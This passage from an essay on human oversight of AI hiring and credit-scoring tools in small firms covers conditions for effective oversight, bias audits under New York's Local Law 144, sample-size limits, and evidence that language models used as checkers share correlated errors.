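| Falling accuracy | Each year, the tool's top choices leave a little sooner | After interest rates rise, more "low-risk" borrowers default | No |

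*Invented examples. The first four are case-level errors and the last three are pattern-level errors.*

A tool is miscalibrated if the probabilities it gives don't match how often the events happen. A few cases won't reveal this. Suppose a small lender makes 40 loans a year to borrowers with a predicted default risk of 5%. If the prediction is right, the lender will see three or fewer defaults in about 86% of years. If the true risk is 9%, it will still see three or fewer in about half of years, so a good year is only weak evidence that the predictions are well calibrated.

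A surprising result is not necessarily absurd. Crootof and colleagues note that people use these tools partly to find relevant factors they wouldn't expect, and that overriding correct but counterintuitive results makes decisions worse. Two different scores for the same CV contradict each other, so an office manager has good reason to distrust at least one of them, but having liked a candidate is not a good reason to distrust a low score.

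She can sometimes find signs of a pattern. If she submits one CV twice, with and without a career break, and the break lowers the score by four points, she has found the deduction without any statistics. But she must already suspect that career breaks affect the score, and the test shows the effect on only one CV, not how the tool treats women or older applicants overall.

A "yes" in the table means only that she could see the error. She still has to open the file.

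### Four conditions for effective oversight

Sterz and colleagues hold that a person's oversight is effective if and only if all four of these conditions are met:

- *Causal power*: she can change what the system does or what happens as a result. A stop button that doesn't work gives her none, and neither does an objection that everyone ignores.
- *Epistemic access*: she knows enough about the situation to recognise a risk and to know which action would reduce it.
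- *Self-control*: she can choose that action and carry it out, which requires her to be attentive and fit to work.
- *Fitting intentions*: she wants to reduce the risk, while giving other people's interests their proper weight.

Sterz and colleagues treat competence as something that makes a person more likely to meet the four conditions, rather than as a fifth condition. Epistemic access doesn't require complete knowledge, so a generalist can have it. How much knowledge is enough depends on the context, and they deliberately leave that open. The conditions are therefore more useful for finding out why oversight is failing than for deciding whether a particular office manager is good enough.

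Each condition can fail separately. The front-desk staff in German banks knew that a customer's income had dropped only because of parental leave, but they couldn't change a red result. In the United States, doctors can formally overrule a software score that rates patients' risk of misusing opioids, but according to Crootof and colleagues, a doctor who does so risks prosecution for overprescribing. An office manager who reads 60 applications between phone calls may have the knowledge and the authority but not the attention.

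Bad intentions can come from the employer rather than the overseer. Between 2016 and 2019, Australia's welfare agency used an automated system called Robodebt to reclaim supposed overpayments. Its employees were responsible for reviewing the debt notices, but TechDispatch reports that performance targets rewarded them for the number of notices issued, and that many employees processed notices without a proper review.

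Hiring creates a subtler conflict, which Sterz and colleagues use as an example. An HR manager has to invite the best candidates and prevent unfairness. If the only way to correct an unfair result is to interview someone who looks weaker on paper, those two duties conflict. A large company can give them to different people, but in the heating company the office manager has both.

The first three conditions are also the ones that Sterz and colleagues set for moral responsibility, which lets them write:

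Effectiveness = moral responsibility + fitting intentions

This bears on Elish's concern. If the office manager had no way of knowing about the career-break deduction, she wasn't morally responsible for it, regardless of her job description. Sterz and colleagues caution that legal responsibility can work differently.

However, the conditions focus on risks from the system and mostly leave out the errors an overseer adds. The fairly skilled overseer from the earlier calculations, who added more errors than she removed, could plausibly meet all four. Gaube and colleagues address this by distinguishing three levels of effectiveness. At the lowest, the overseer takes over when the AI fails, and at the next, she detects its errors. Only the highest level, which they call synergy, is good enough when the tool is accurate, because it requires her to correct wrong outputs and also leave right ones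 alone.

### What organisations wrongly take for granted

TechDispatch lists 12 mistaken assumptions about human oversight. In several of them, organisations assume that one of the four conditions holds, for example that overseers have authority, know what to do, are able to do it or have the right intentions. England's exams regulator had an external advisory group when it used an algorithm to set grades in 2020, but the group had no power to change how the regulator applied the algorithm.

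The two assumptions about the technology are that a system will meet only the conditions its designers planned for and that it will hand unusual cases to a person. Both matter to a generalist overseer. A hiring tool trained only on experienced staff may give a school leaver an ordinary-looking score with no warning, so the overseer has to notice the mismatch herself.

A decision can still be automated even if a human supervises it. Where staff rely heavily on a system's recommendations, TechDispatch advises organisations to treat the system as if it were operating on its own. The heating company would therefore ask whether it would be content to let the tool reject applicants without human review. If not, a quick look from the office manager shouldn't make using the tool acceptable.

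TechDispatch also adapts the four conditions, but replaces self-control with the ability to override the system when appropriate. The new condition nearly repeats the first and leaves out the overseer who has the necessary powers but is too tired or busy to use them. The report does cover time pressure and working conditions elsewhere.

### Dividing the work into layers

Gaube and colleagues divide oversight so that one person does not have to see everything. Their framework separates real-time oversight of individual outputs, systemic oversight of the AI's behavior over many cases, and compliance oversight to enforce laws and contracts.

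In their hiring example, a tool transcribes recorded interviews and rates each applicant's suitability from 0 to 100%. It learned from 1,000 earlier applicants. Poor sound makes the transcripts less accurate, especially for people whose first language isn't English, and this can lower their ratings.

The hiring manager oversees the tool in real time. Software warns her about poor audio and transcription errors, and she can then ignore the rating and assess the applicant herself. She doesn't need to know how the model turns words into a percentage. A technician watches for shifts in the ratings of particular groups, and compliance officers judge whether a reported problem is a fairness issue. The technician and the compliance officers can both stop the tool.

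The example shows how one fault can appear both in a single recording and across a group. Anyone who plays a recording can hear that it is bad, but it takes many recordings to show that non-native speakers lose points as a group. The arrangement has not been put into practice, and nobody has tested whether it catches more errors. Writing it down revealed a risk that each of the two overseers would leave a problem to the other.

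At the heating company, the office manager covers the first layer and nobody covers the other two. The firm's oversight can therefore be inadequate even if she does her part well, and making her responsible for all three layers wouldn't fix that.

### Are AI tools like other instruments?

People competently use many instruments that they couldn't evaluate. A nurse may not know how a blood-pressure monitor turns vibrations in the cuff into two numbers, but a good nurse still chooses the right cuff, repeats a reading that doesn't fit the patient, and stops using a monitor that gives a different result every time. These skills resemble those in the first four rows of the table of errors, so it seems reasonable to ask the same of an office manager.

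But the nurse relies on other people who have tested the monitor against a reference and recheck it periodically. Crootof and colleagues compare AI rules with those for railways, nuclear reactors and medical devices, where an authority regulates safety directly or can refuse to license a product. Under the 2021 draft of the AI Act, by contrast, providers of most high-risk systems would have assessed their own compliance. The adopted act still allows self-assessment for hiring and credit tools.

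Hiring tools are also harder to calibrate. A shop manager can check a scale with a one-kilogram weight, but no applicant has an agreed suitability score against which to check a hiring tool. Credit scores are somewhat easier to check, at least for the loans a lender grants. A provider can also retrain its model between two vacancies without the office manager seeing any difference on her screen, whereas a scale works the same way from month to month.

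Even heavily regulated instruments can mislead competent people. In the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, an instrument showed that a valve was closed when it was open, and no instrument showed whether water covered the reactor core. The operators then took steps that uncovered the core. Crootof and colleagues explain that this looked at first like human error, but the operators were acting on their instrument readings. The office manager's screen also doesn't show group bias, so she could miss it however careful she is.

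The analogy therefore suggests that she can be competent without evaluating the model if someone else has evaluated it for this kind of job and she knows what they found. Green and the defenders disagree less on this than they first appear to. Green would let an algorithm influence a decision if it had passed rigorous, transparent tests for the task and the decision needed little human discretion. For decisions that need a lot of discretion, Green would give a trustworthy algorithm only a limited role and an untrustworthy one none. Choosing one person for a team of 20 surely needs discretion, so by Green's standard the heating company shouldn't use an untested general-purpose score, however capable its office manager is.

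### A definition of competence

Competence has to be defined for a particular tool and decision, because someone who checks job applications well may not know how to check a credit score. An overseer is competent for that tool and decision if she can do the following in her normal working time.

| Ability | How the firm can check it |
|---|---|
| Explain what the tool is for, what information it uses and where it is known to fail | Show her several cases, some outside the intended use, and ask which ones the tool shouldn't score |
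| Find wrong inputs and missing facts | Plant errors in old files and count how many she catches |
| Leave sound recommendations alone | Count how many she rejects in the same test, then work out whether she would prevent more errors than she adds |
| Get relevant information that the tool lacks | Read the reasons for her past overrides and see whether they cite facts or impressions |
| Change a result or stop using the tool | Have her do it once and see whether the change takes effect and how the owner reacts |
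| Say which errors she can't see, and report a suspected pattern | Ask her for examples, and ask whom she would tell |

In Sterz and colleagues' terms, the fifth ability is causal power, and most of the others are kinds of epistemic access. The requirement of normal working time covers much of what they mean by self-control. Fitting intentions are not on the list because an employer can't test them well, although it can check whether its own targets and reactions discourage the overseer from objecting.

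The table requires her to know the subject, but not to read code, explain an algorithm or calculate an error rate. TechDispatch suggests that overseeing a mortgage applicant's credit score may take expertise in finance. A shop manager might therefore be competent to question a regular customer's missed payment but not a score based on a company's accounts.

The ability to leave sound recommendations alone is the hardest to establish with a small test. The definition is also stricter than the law on this point, because none of the five sets of rules described earlier requires an overseer to prevent more errors than she causes.

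An overseer with these abilities should pass California's test for human involvement and meet the competence standards in the European guidelines on Article 22 of the GDPR and the British regulator's guidance. In Colorado, she would also need training and the provider's account of the main factors behind a score. Without that account, she can't carry out a proper review, however able she is.

The AI Act is harder to satisfy. Crootof and colleagues criticised the 2021 draft for not requiring firms to train overseers or give them authority, and Article 26(2) of the final act requires both. The six abilities would probably count as the "necessary competence", but the firm would still have to give her training and support. The abilities wouldn't cover everything in Article 14. Under that article, overseers should be able to notice unexpected performance, some of which shows only across many cases.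 But the abilities go further than Article 14 in covering a system's input, where a generalist has the best chance of finding a mistake. Sterz and colleagues observe that the article mentions interpreting a system's output but not understanding its input.

The laws on automated decisions also consider what the overseer did in each case. The office manager could pass every check in the table and still have rejected 45 applicants without opening their files.

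## What can a firm with few staff and few cases do?

The heating company has too few cases to measure errors in its tool that only show up as patterns. Outsiders could measure some of these errors for the firm, and the firm can take its own precautions. In the smallest firms, though, those precautions can take longer than doing the work without the tool.

### How little 60 applicants can show

Suppose the tool shortlists six of 30 men and three of 30 women. The women's rate is half the men's, well below the 80% minimum that US regulators use as a rule of thumb (the four-fifths rule). But if someone drew the nine names at random, a gap at least this large in either direction would appear about 47% of the time (*p* = 0.47 by Fisher's exact test, a standard method for small samples).

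The office manager usually interviews six people, and a shortlist of five men and one woman would give a *p*-value of 0.19. Only an all-male or all-female shortlist would give a value below the conventional threshold of 0.05, and even a badly biased tool might rarely produce such a shortlist.

Singh, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *A Brief Tutorial on Sample Size Calculations for Fairness Audits*, give a formula for the number of people an audit needs. For two groups of equal size, it becomes:

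People per group = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*s*₁(1 − *s*₁) + *s*₂(1 − *s*₂)] / (*s*₁ − *s*₂)²

Here *s*₁ and *s*₂ are the groups' true selection rates. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. Rates of 20% and 10% require 196 people per group, or 392 in all. The heating company would need three to seven years of vacancies to reach that number, and the provider could change the model several times in the meantime. Finding out whether the tool rejects *suitable* women more often than suitable men takes even more people. In Singh and colleagues' example, this comparison needed about 1.6 times as many, and someone also has to know who was suitable.

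Finding no errors in a small number of cases also proves little. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) remind surgeons of the "rule of three" in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*. The rule says that if a complication hasn't occurred in *n* patients, its true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*. An office manager who checks 30 recommendations and finds no errors therefore can't rule out an error rate of about 10%. To bring that limit down to 1%, she would have to check 300 without finding an error.

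Having few cases also makes it hard for rejected applicants to prove discrimination. Wisconsin DWD's *Adequacy of sample size and statistical evidence* describes an age discrimination claim that failed partly because seven years of hires for one maintenance job were too few. Constangy's *Woefully thin statistics doom adverse impact claim* reports a similar outcome for a man who challenged a promotion process. A small firm with a biased tool may therefore face little risk of losing such a case, and little pressure to check the tool for bias.

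When an employer's own numbers are too small to be reliable, US guidelines in the Code of Federal Regulations (2024) provide for using results from a longer period or from the same procedure in similar circumstances elsewhere. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal law on job discrimination, is moving to withdraw its guidance. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported that the proposal had gone to the White House for review, and the National Law Review gives January 2027 as the projected date. Whether or not the guidance is withdrawn, somebody has to combine results from many firms to get reliable numbers.

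### What the provider can see

The provider is the obvious choice to do this analysis. If it had 500 customers like the heating company, each with one vacancy a year, it would have data on 30,000 applicants a year. If half were women, that would be enough to detect a difference between a 10% interview rate for one sex and a 9% rate for the other. One analysis would serve every customer, so the cost to each would be tiny.

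The best evidence of how this works in practice comes from New York City. Since July 2023, its Local Law 144 has required employers that use certain automated hiring tools to get an independent bias audit every year and publish a summary. Auditors are allowed to pool data from several employers. For *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) collected all 116 audits they could find from the law's first 16 months. JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington had posted audits of HireVue's tools that seemed to share some underlying results, possibly because their data had been pooled.

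Pooling data from several employers solves the sample-size problem but can hide what happens at a particular firm. Suppose the tool selects 15% of men and 5% of women for technical jobs, and the reverse for office jobs. With equal numbers of applicants, the pooled rate is 10% for both men and women. Employers also set different cut-offs. Gerchick and colleagues often couldn't tell how much of an employer's own data, if any, was in the audit on its website, and they couldn't identify the job in 62% of audits.

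Missing data is the other large problem. In 83% of audits, the race or sex of some applicants was unknown. Suppose a tool selects 20 of 100 men and 18 of 100 women, and another 60 applicants didn't give their sex. The audit reports a ratio of 0.90. If all 60 were women and the tool rejected them all, the true ratio would be 0.56. Gerchick and colleagues did this worst-case calculation and found that 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. They consider the worst case unlikely. When they assumed that the missing applicants resembled the others, the share fell to 28%.

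A provider also has a commercial reason to describe its results generously. One wrote that its audit ensured its screening features "are not influenced by any biases", although the public version of the audit didn't show how many applicants were in each group. Providers' documents for individual decisions may also be inadequate. The law firm Seyfarth warns in *Colorado Releases Proposed Rules for Its AI and Chatbot Safety Laws* (2026) that employers may need explanations and records of data sources that they don't currently get from providers.

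The office manager can still ask the provider useful questions, which it can answer in an email if it has tested the tool. She can ask how many applicants for similar jobs the test included, and how many of them had unknown sex or race. She can also ask which version of the tool the test covered and what the results were among the top tenth of applicants, which is the part of the list she uses.

### Who audits, and who checks the auditors?

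An independent auditor has less reason to overstate how well the tool works, but somebody still has to pay for the audit. Published fees are hard to find. If an audit cost £5,000, it would cancel out the heating company's savings from the tool on 33 to 53 vacancies, at the earlier assumed labour cost of £25 to £40 an hour. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, describe software that their audit firm built to streamline New York's audits. Automation could lower the price, but it can't make up for a shortage of applicants, and the paper lists data requirements and data reliability among the problems they met.

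When a firm has too little data of its own, New York lets it use "test data" instead. Gerchick and colleagues found that 16% of audit reports used test data. One auditor had generated applicants' scores with a random number function, so the results can't show how the tool treats anyone. Another auditor passed tools even when most applicants' demographic data were missing, and the researchers found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool.

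The law's measure for tools that give scores is poorly suited to a short interview list because it compares the share of each group that scores above the median. With 30 men and 30 women, 15 of each could score in the top half, giving a perfect ratio of 1, even if the six highest scorers were all men. Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023) conclude in *Local Law 144* that the measure can't reliably detect bias. They work for Holistic AI, one of the firms that most often carry out these audits, so they were criticising a measure their own employer has to use.

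*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the law also leaves open whether the audit covers only the tool or the whole decision, including the people involved. That is a large gap for a firm with an overseer, because an audit of the tool alone wouldn't show whether her overrides reduce a bias or add to it.

An employer can avoid the audit by giving people the main role in the decision, according to Fisher Phillips' *New York Lawmakers Aim to Close Loopholes*. The rule lets human oversight replace an audit, even though overseers and auditors catch different errors. This exemption may partly explain why audits are rare. Consumer Reports' *New Research* reports a search that found 14 audit reports among 267 employers. The underlying paper, *Null Compliance* (2024), doesn't treat a missing report as proof that an employer broke the law, because employers have so much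 freedom to decide whether the law covers their tool. It also suggests that employers may publish favourable audits and withhold the rest, since a bad result could invite a lawsuit.

Regulators cost the firm nothing and don't sell tools, but New York City's did little checking. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises the state comptroller's December 2025 review of the city department that enforces the law. The department had found one problem in 32 companies' audits, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. They also made test calls to the city's hotline about AI hiring tools, and 75% never reached the department. The department has since agreed to most of the recommended changes.

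Federal data won't fill the gap. The main federal report on workforce demographics never covered the heating company. Only private employers with at least 100 staff had to file it, according to *EEOC Proposes to Rescind All EEO Reporting and Recordkeeping Requirements* (Paretti, Gokturk and Goldstein, 2026). The EEOC (2026) has also proposed ending employers' demographic reports.

A trade association might suit small firms better than any of these, though there seems to be no published example of one monitoring a hiring tool for its members. If 120 heating companies used the same tool and each had 60 applicants a year, the association would have data on 7,200 applicants for fairly similar jobs, enough to tell a 10% interview rate from an 8% one. A £5,000 audit would cost each member about £42. Suppliers already pool their customers' payment records in a similar way through Credit2B. But members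 would have to use the same tool, collect the same data and share it lawfully, and an association that earned commission from recommending a tool would share the provider's incentive to sell it.

Gaube and colleagues say several organisations can share oversight, but only if someone explicitly assigns each task. At present, a small firm can easily assume its provider is watching for bias while the provider assumes its customers are.

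### Precautions inside the firm

A firm can take several precautions without outside help, but they look different in an even smaller business. For example, an imaginary joinery with six staff gets 25 applications for a post, and the owner draws up the shortlist, makes the hire and handles any complaint.

The office manager would learn most by reading some of the files she would otherwise reject unread. After reading the tool's top 15, she has 45 left. She could pick ten and count those she would have invited ahead of one of her six. The ten have to be picked at random, because files that catch her eye will reflect her own assumptions. If she does this for three vacancies and finds nobody, there could still, by the rule of three, be four or five overlooked applicants in each. At the joinery, where the owner reads the tool's top eight, a sample of ten would cover more than half of the remaining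 17, so reading all 17 would make more sense.

The firm should decide beforehand what result would make it stop using the tool. It could stop if two or more of the ten sampled applicants deserved an interview. If only two of the 45 deserved one, this rule would make the firm stop about 5% of the time, and if nine did, about 65% of the time. Other conditions need no sampling, such as a large change in the score when someone submits the same CV again, or a new version of the tool without new test results. Writing the conditions down matters most at the joinery, because the owner who chose and paid for the tool will also judge whether it has failed. The owner could give a copy to the bookkeeper who pays the subscription.

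Having few cases matters less when the firm tests the tool directly. Comparing one CV with and without a career break gives a hint, but the office manager would learn more by having the tool score two versions of each of ten old CVs, with the same jobs and total experience but a two-year gap in one version. If the gap made no difference and scores varied only at random, the chance that all ten CVs would score lower with the gap is less than one in 1,000. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) proposes auditing individual decisions in a similar way. The method is harder to use in lending, where a score may depend on a real person's payment history.

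A log of reasons also becomes more useful over time. After a few vacancies, the office manager might notice that most of her sound overrides involved foreign job titles. That wouldn't prove bias, but she could then check every CV with a foreign job title. At the joinery, the owner could also reread the logged reasons a few days later, when a weak one may be easier to spot, though the owner would still have the same blind spots.

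An appeal lets a rejected applicant, who knows their own history best, supply facts that the CV leaves out, such as that a short job was a fixed-term contract. Three appeals at 15 minutes each would take 45 minutes. The firm has to offer appeals before it fills the post, so the office manager might allow three working days for them before confirming her interviews. Applicants can't see the career-break deduction, so appeals won't reveal it. Confident people are also probably more likely to appeal.

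Someone other than the first decision-maker should hear the appeal. Colorado's August draft, as Seyfarth describes it, called for a reviewer who was independent of the original decision-maker and not that person's subordinate, "where feasible". At the heating company, the owner can be that reviewer. The joinery has nobody suitable, because the owner makes the first decision and everyone else works for the owner. Two small firms could review each other's contested rejections, but each would have to tell applicants that an outsider might see their files, and the visiting owner would need to know something about the job.

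The firm could also limit the tool to tasks whose results a person can check against the original, such as finding a driving licence in a CV. If the office manager had used AI only to translate the Portuguese job title, she would have seen the applicant's hotel experience herself. A summary is riskier because she can't see what it leaves out unless she opens the CV. A limited tool might also bring fewer legal duties, since the August draft excluded certain low-risk functions, including translation, summarisation and scheduling, but the firm would have to check the adopted text.

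### Asking a second AI to check the first

Someone who works alone could use a second AI to check the first. It is cheap and could read all 60 files in minutes, but its value as a checker depends on whether it makes different mistakes from the first.

Suppose the hiring tool and the second AI both give yes/no recommendations, and each is wrong about ten of 100 applicants. If their mistakes are unrelated, they will both be wrong about only one applicant. They will agree on 82, and 81 of those answers will be right. The office manager could concentrate on the 18 disagreements. But if the second AI repeats eight of the tool's ten mistakes, they will agree on 96 applicants and be wrong about eight of them. That is an error rate of 8.3%, hardly better than the tool's own 10%.

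Recent evidence suggests that AI models make many of the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 language models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong answers each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. More accurate models had more similar errors, so better models won't necessarily be better at catching each other's mistakes.

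They also had 20 models rate how well 60 résumés fitted 30 jobs, and compared a sample of the ratings with human ones. For two typical models from different companies, the correlation between their errors was about 0.65, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means they rise and fall together. It was only 0.02 higher for models from the same company, a difference that chance could explain. A firm therefore can't count on a model from a different company for an independent opinion. The true correlation may be somewhat lower, because any quirk in the human ratings appears as an error shared by all the models.

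Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, tested newer systems on 5,003 judgements about essays, chemistry answers, chatbot replies and similar texts. They compared two decision models, which return probabilities without written reasons, with three low-cost language models from different companies. Despite their different designs, the language models shared most of the decision models' confident errors. When the decision model Jev was confidently wrong, 96% of the language models' verdicts gave the same wrong answer, compared with about 50% expected if their errors were independent. For the other decision model, the figures were 86.5% and about 48%.

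Rao and Callison-Burch also calculated the effect of passing a decision model's uncertain cases to a language model. Even with the best cut-off chosen in hindsight, accuracy rose by at most 2.7 percentage points over the best single model. Results were similar with more expensive language models. None of these tasks involved hiring, and on the graded scales the models may have applied a stricter convention than the human raters, in which case some shared "errors" would reflect different standards. Still, the results give a small firm little reason to treat agreement between two AIs as confirmation.

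A second AI could still be useful for narrow checks, such as comparing the jobs and dates in a CV with those the hiring tool extracted. If they didn't match, the office manager would check the original CV. Asking the second AI whether the ranking is fair would be much less useful, since it might make the same assumption that led to the career-break deduction. And if both AIs favour the same applicant, she may find it harder to trust a sound objection of her own.

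When hiring tools share errors, an applicant whom one firm's tool misjudges may be misjudged at the next firm too. In a simulation by Kim and colleagues, 20 firms each picked a language model at random and interviewed their top quarter of applicants. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with 0.3% if the firms had chosen applicants independently at random. Some of that overlap is legitimate, because applicants who are a poor match for the job should do badly everywhere.

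### Doing without the tool

Some New York employers chose not to use automated hiring tools after the audit law took effect, even without enforcement, according to Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024). A small firm can make the same choice simply because its staff don't have time to oversee such a tool.

| Task for one vacancy | Heating company, 60 applicants | Joinery, 25 applicants |
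|---|---|---|
| Read the tool's top names | 75 minutes (15 files) | 40 minutes (8 files) |
| Read ten random files from the rest | 50 minutes | 50 minutes |
| Test ten pairs of CVs | 60 minutes | 60 minutes |
| Answer appeals | 45 minutes (three) | 15 minutes (one) |
| **Total with the tool** | **3 hours 50 minutes** | **2 hours 45 minutes** |
| **Read every application instead** | **5 hours** | **2 hours 5 minutes** |

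*Assumes five minutes per file, an hour for the paired test and 15 minutes per appeal.*

The joinery's owner would save 40 minutes by ignoring the tool and reading everything. The owner could skip the paired test and save a little time overall, but would then know even less about the tool.

A firm that reads every file itself may still choose badly. The 15 firms that introduced a job test got workers who stayed longer, so an employer that turns down a tool with similar evidence for the job it is filling may hire worse people. People reading without a tool also have biases, and the office manager's attention may fade by the fiftieth file. The case for doing without a tool is strongest when nobody has tested it on similar jobs, because the firm would have the work of checking it and no evidence of a benefit.

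A small lender may reach a different answer, because a clerk who handles hundreds of applications a year would save much more time, and the lender could gradually learn from repayment records how the tool performs on approved loans. A shop that sells on credit only a few times a year could instead ask for a deposit or leave the decision to an outside finance company, although that company may well use its own score.

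At the heating company, the tool still saves 70 minutes of staff time per vacancy after all the checks. That time is worth about £29 to £47, before deducting the subscription fee.
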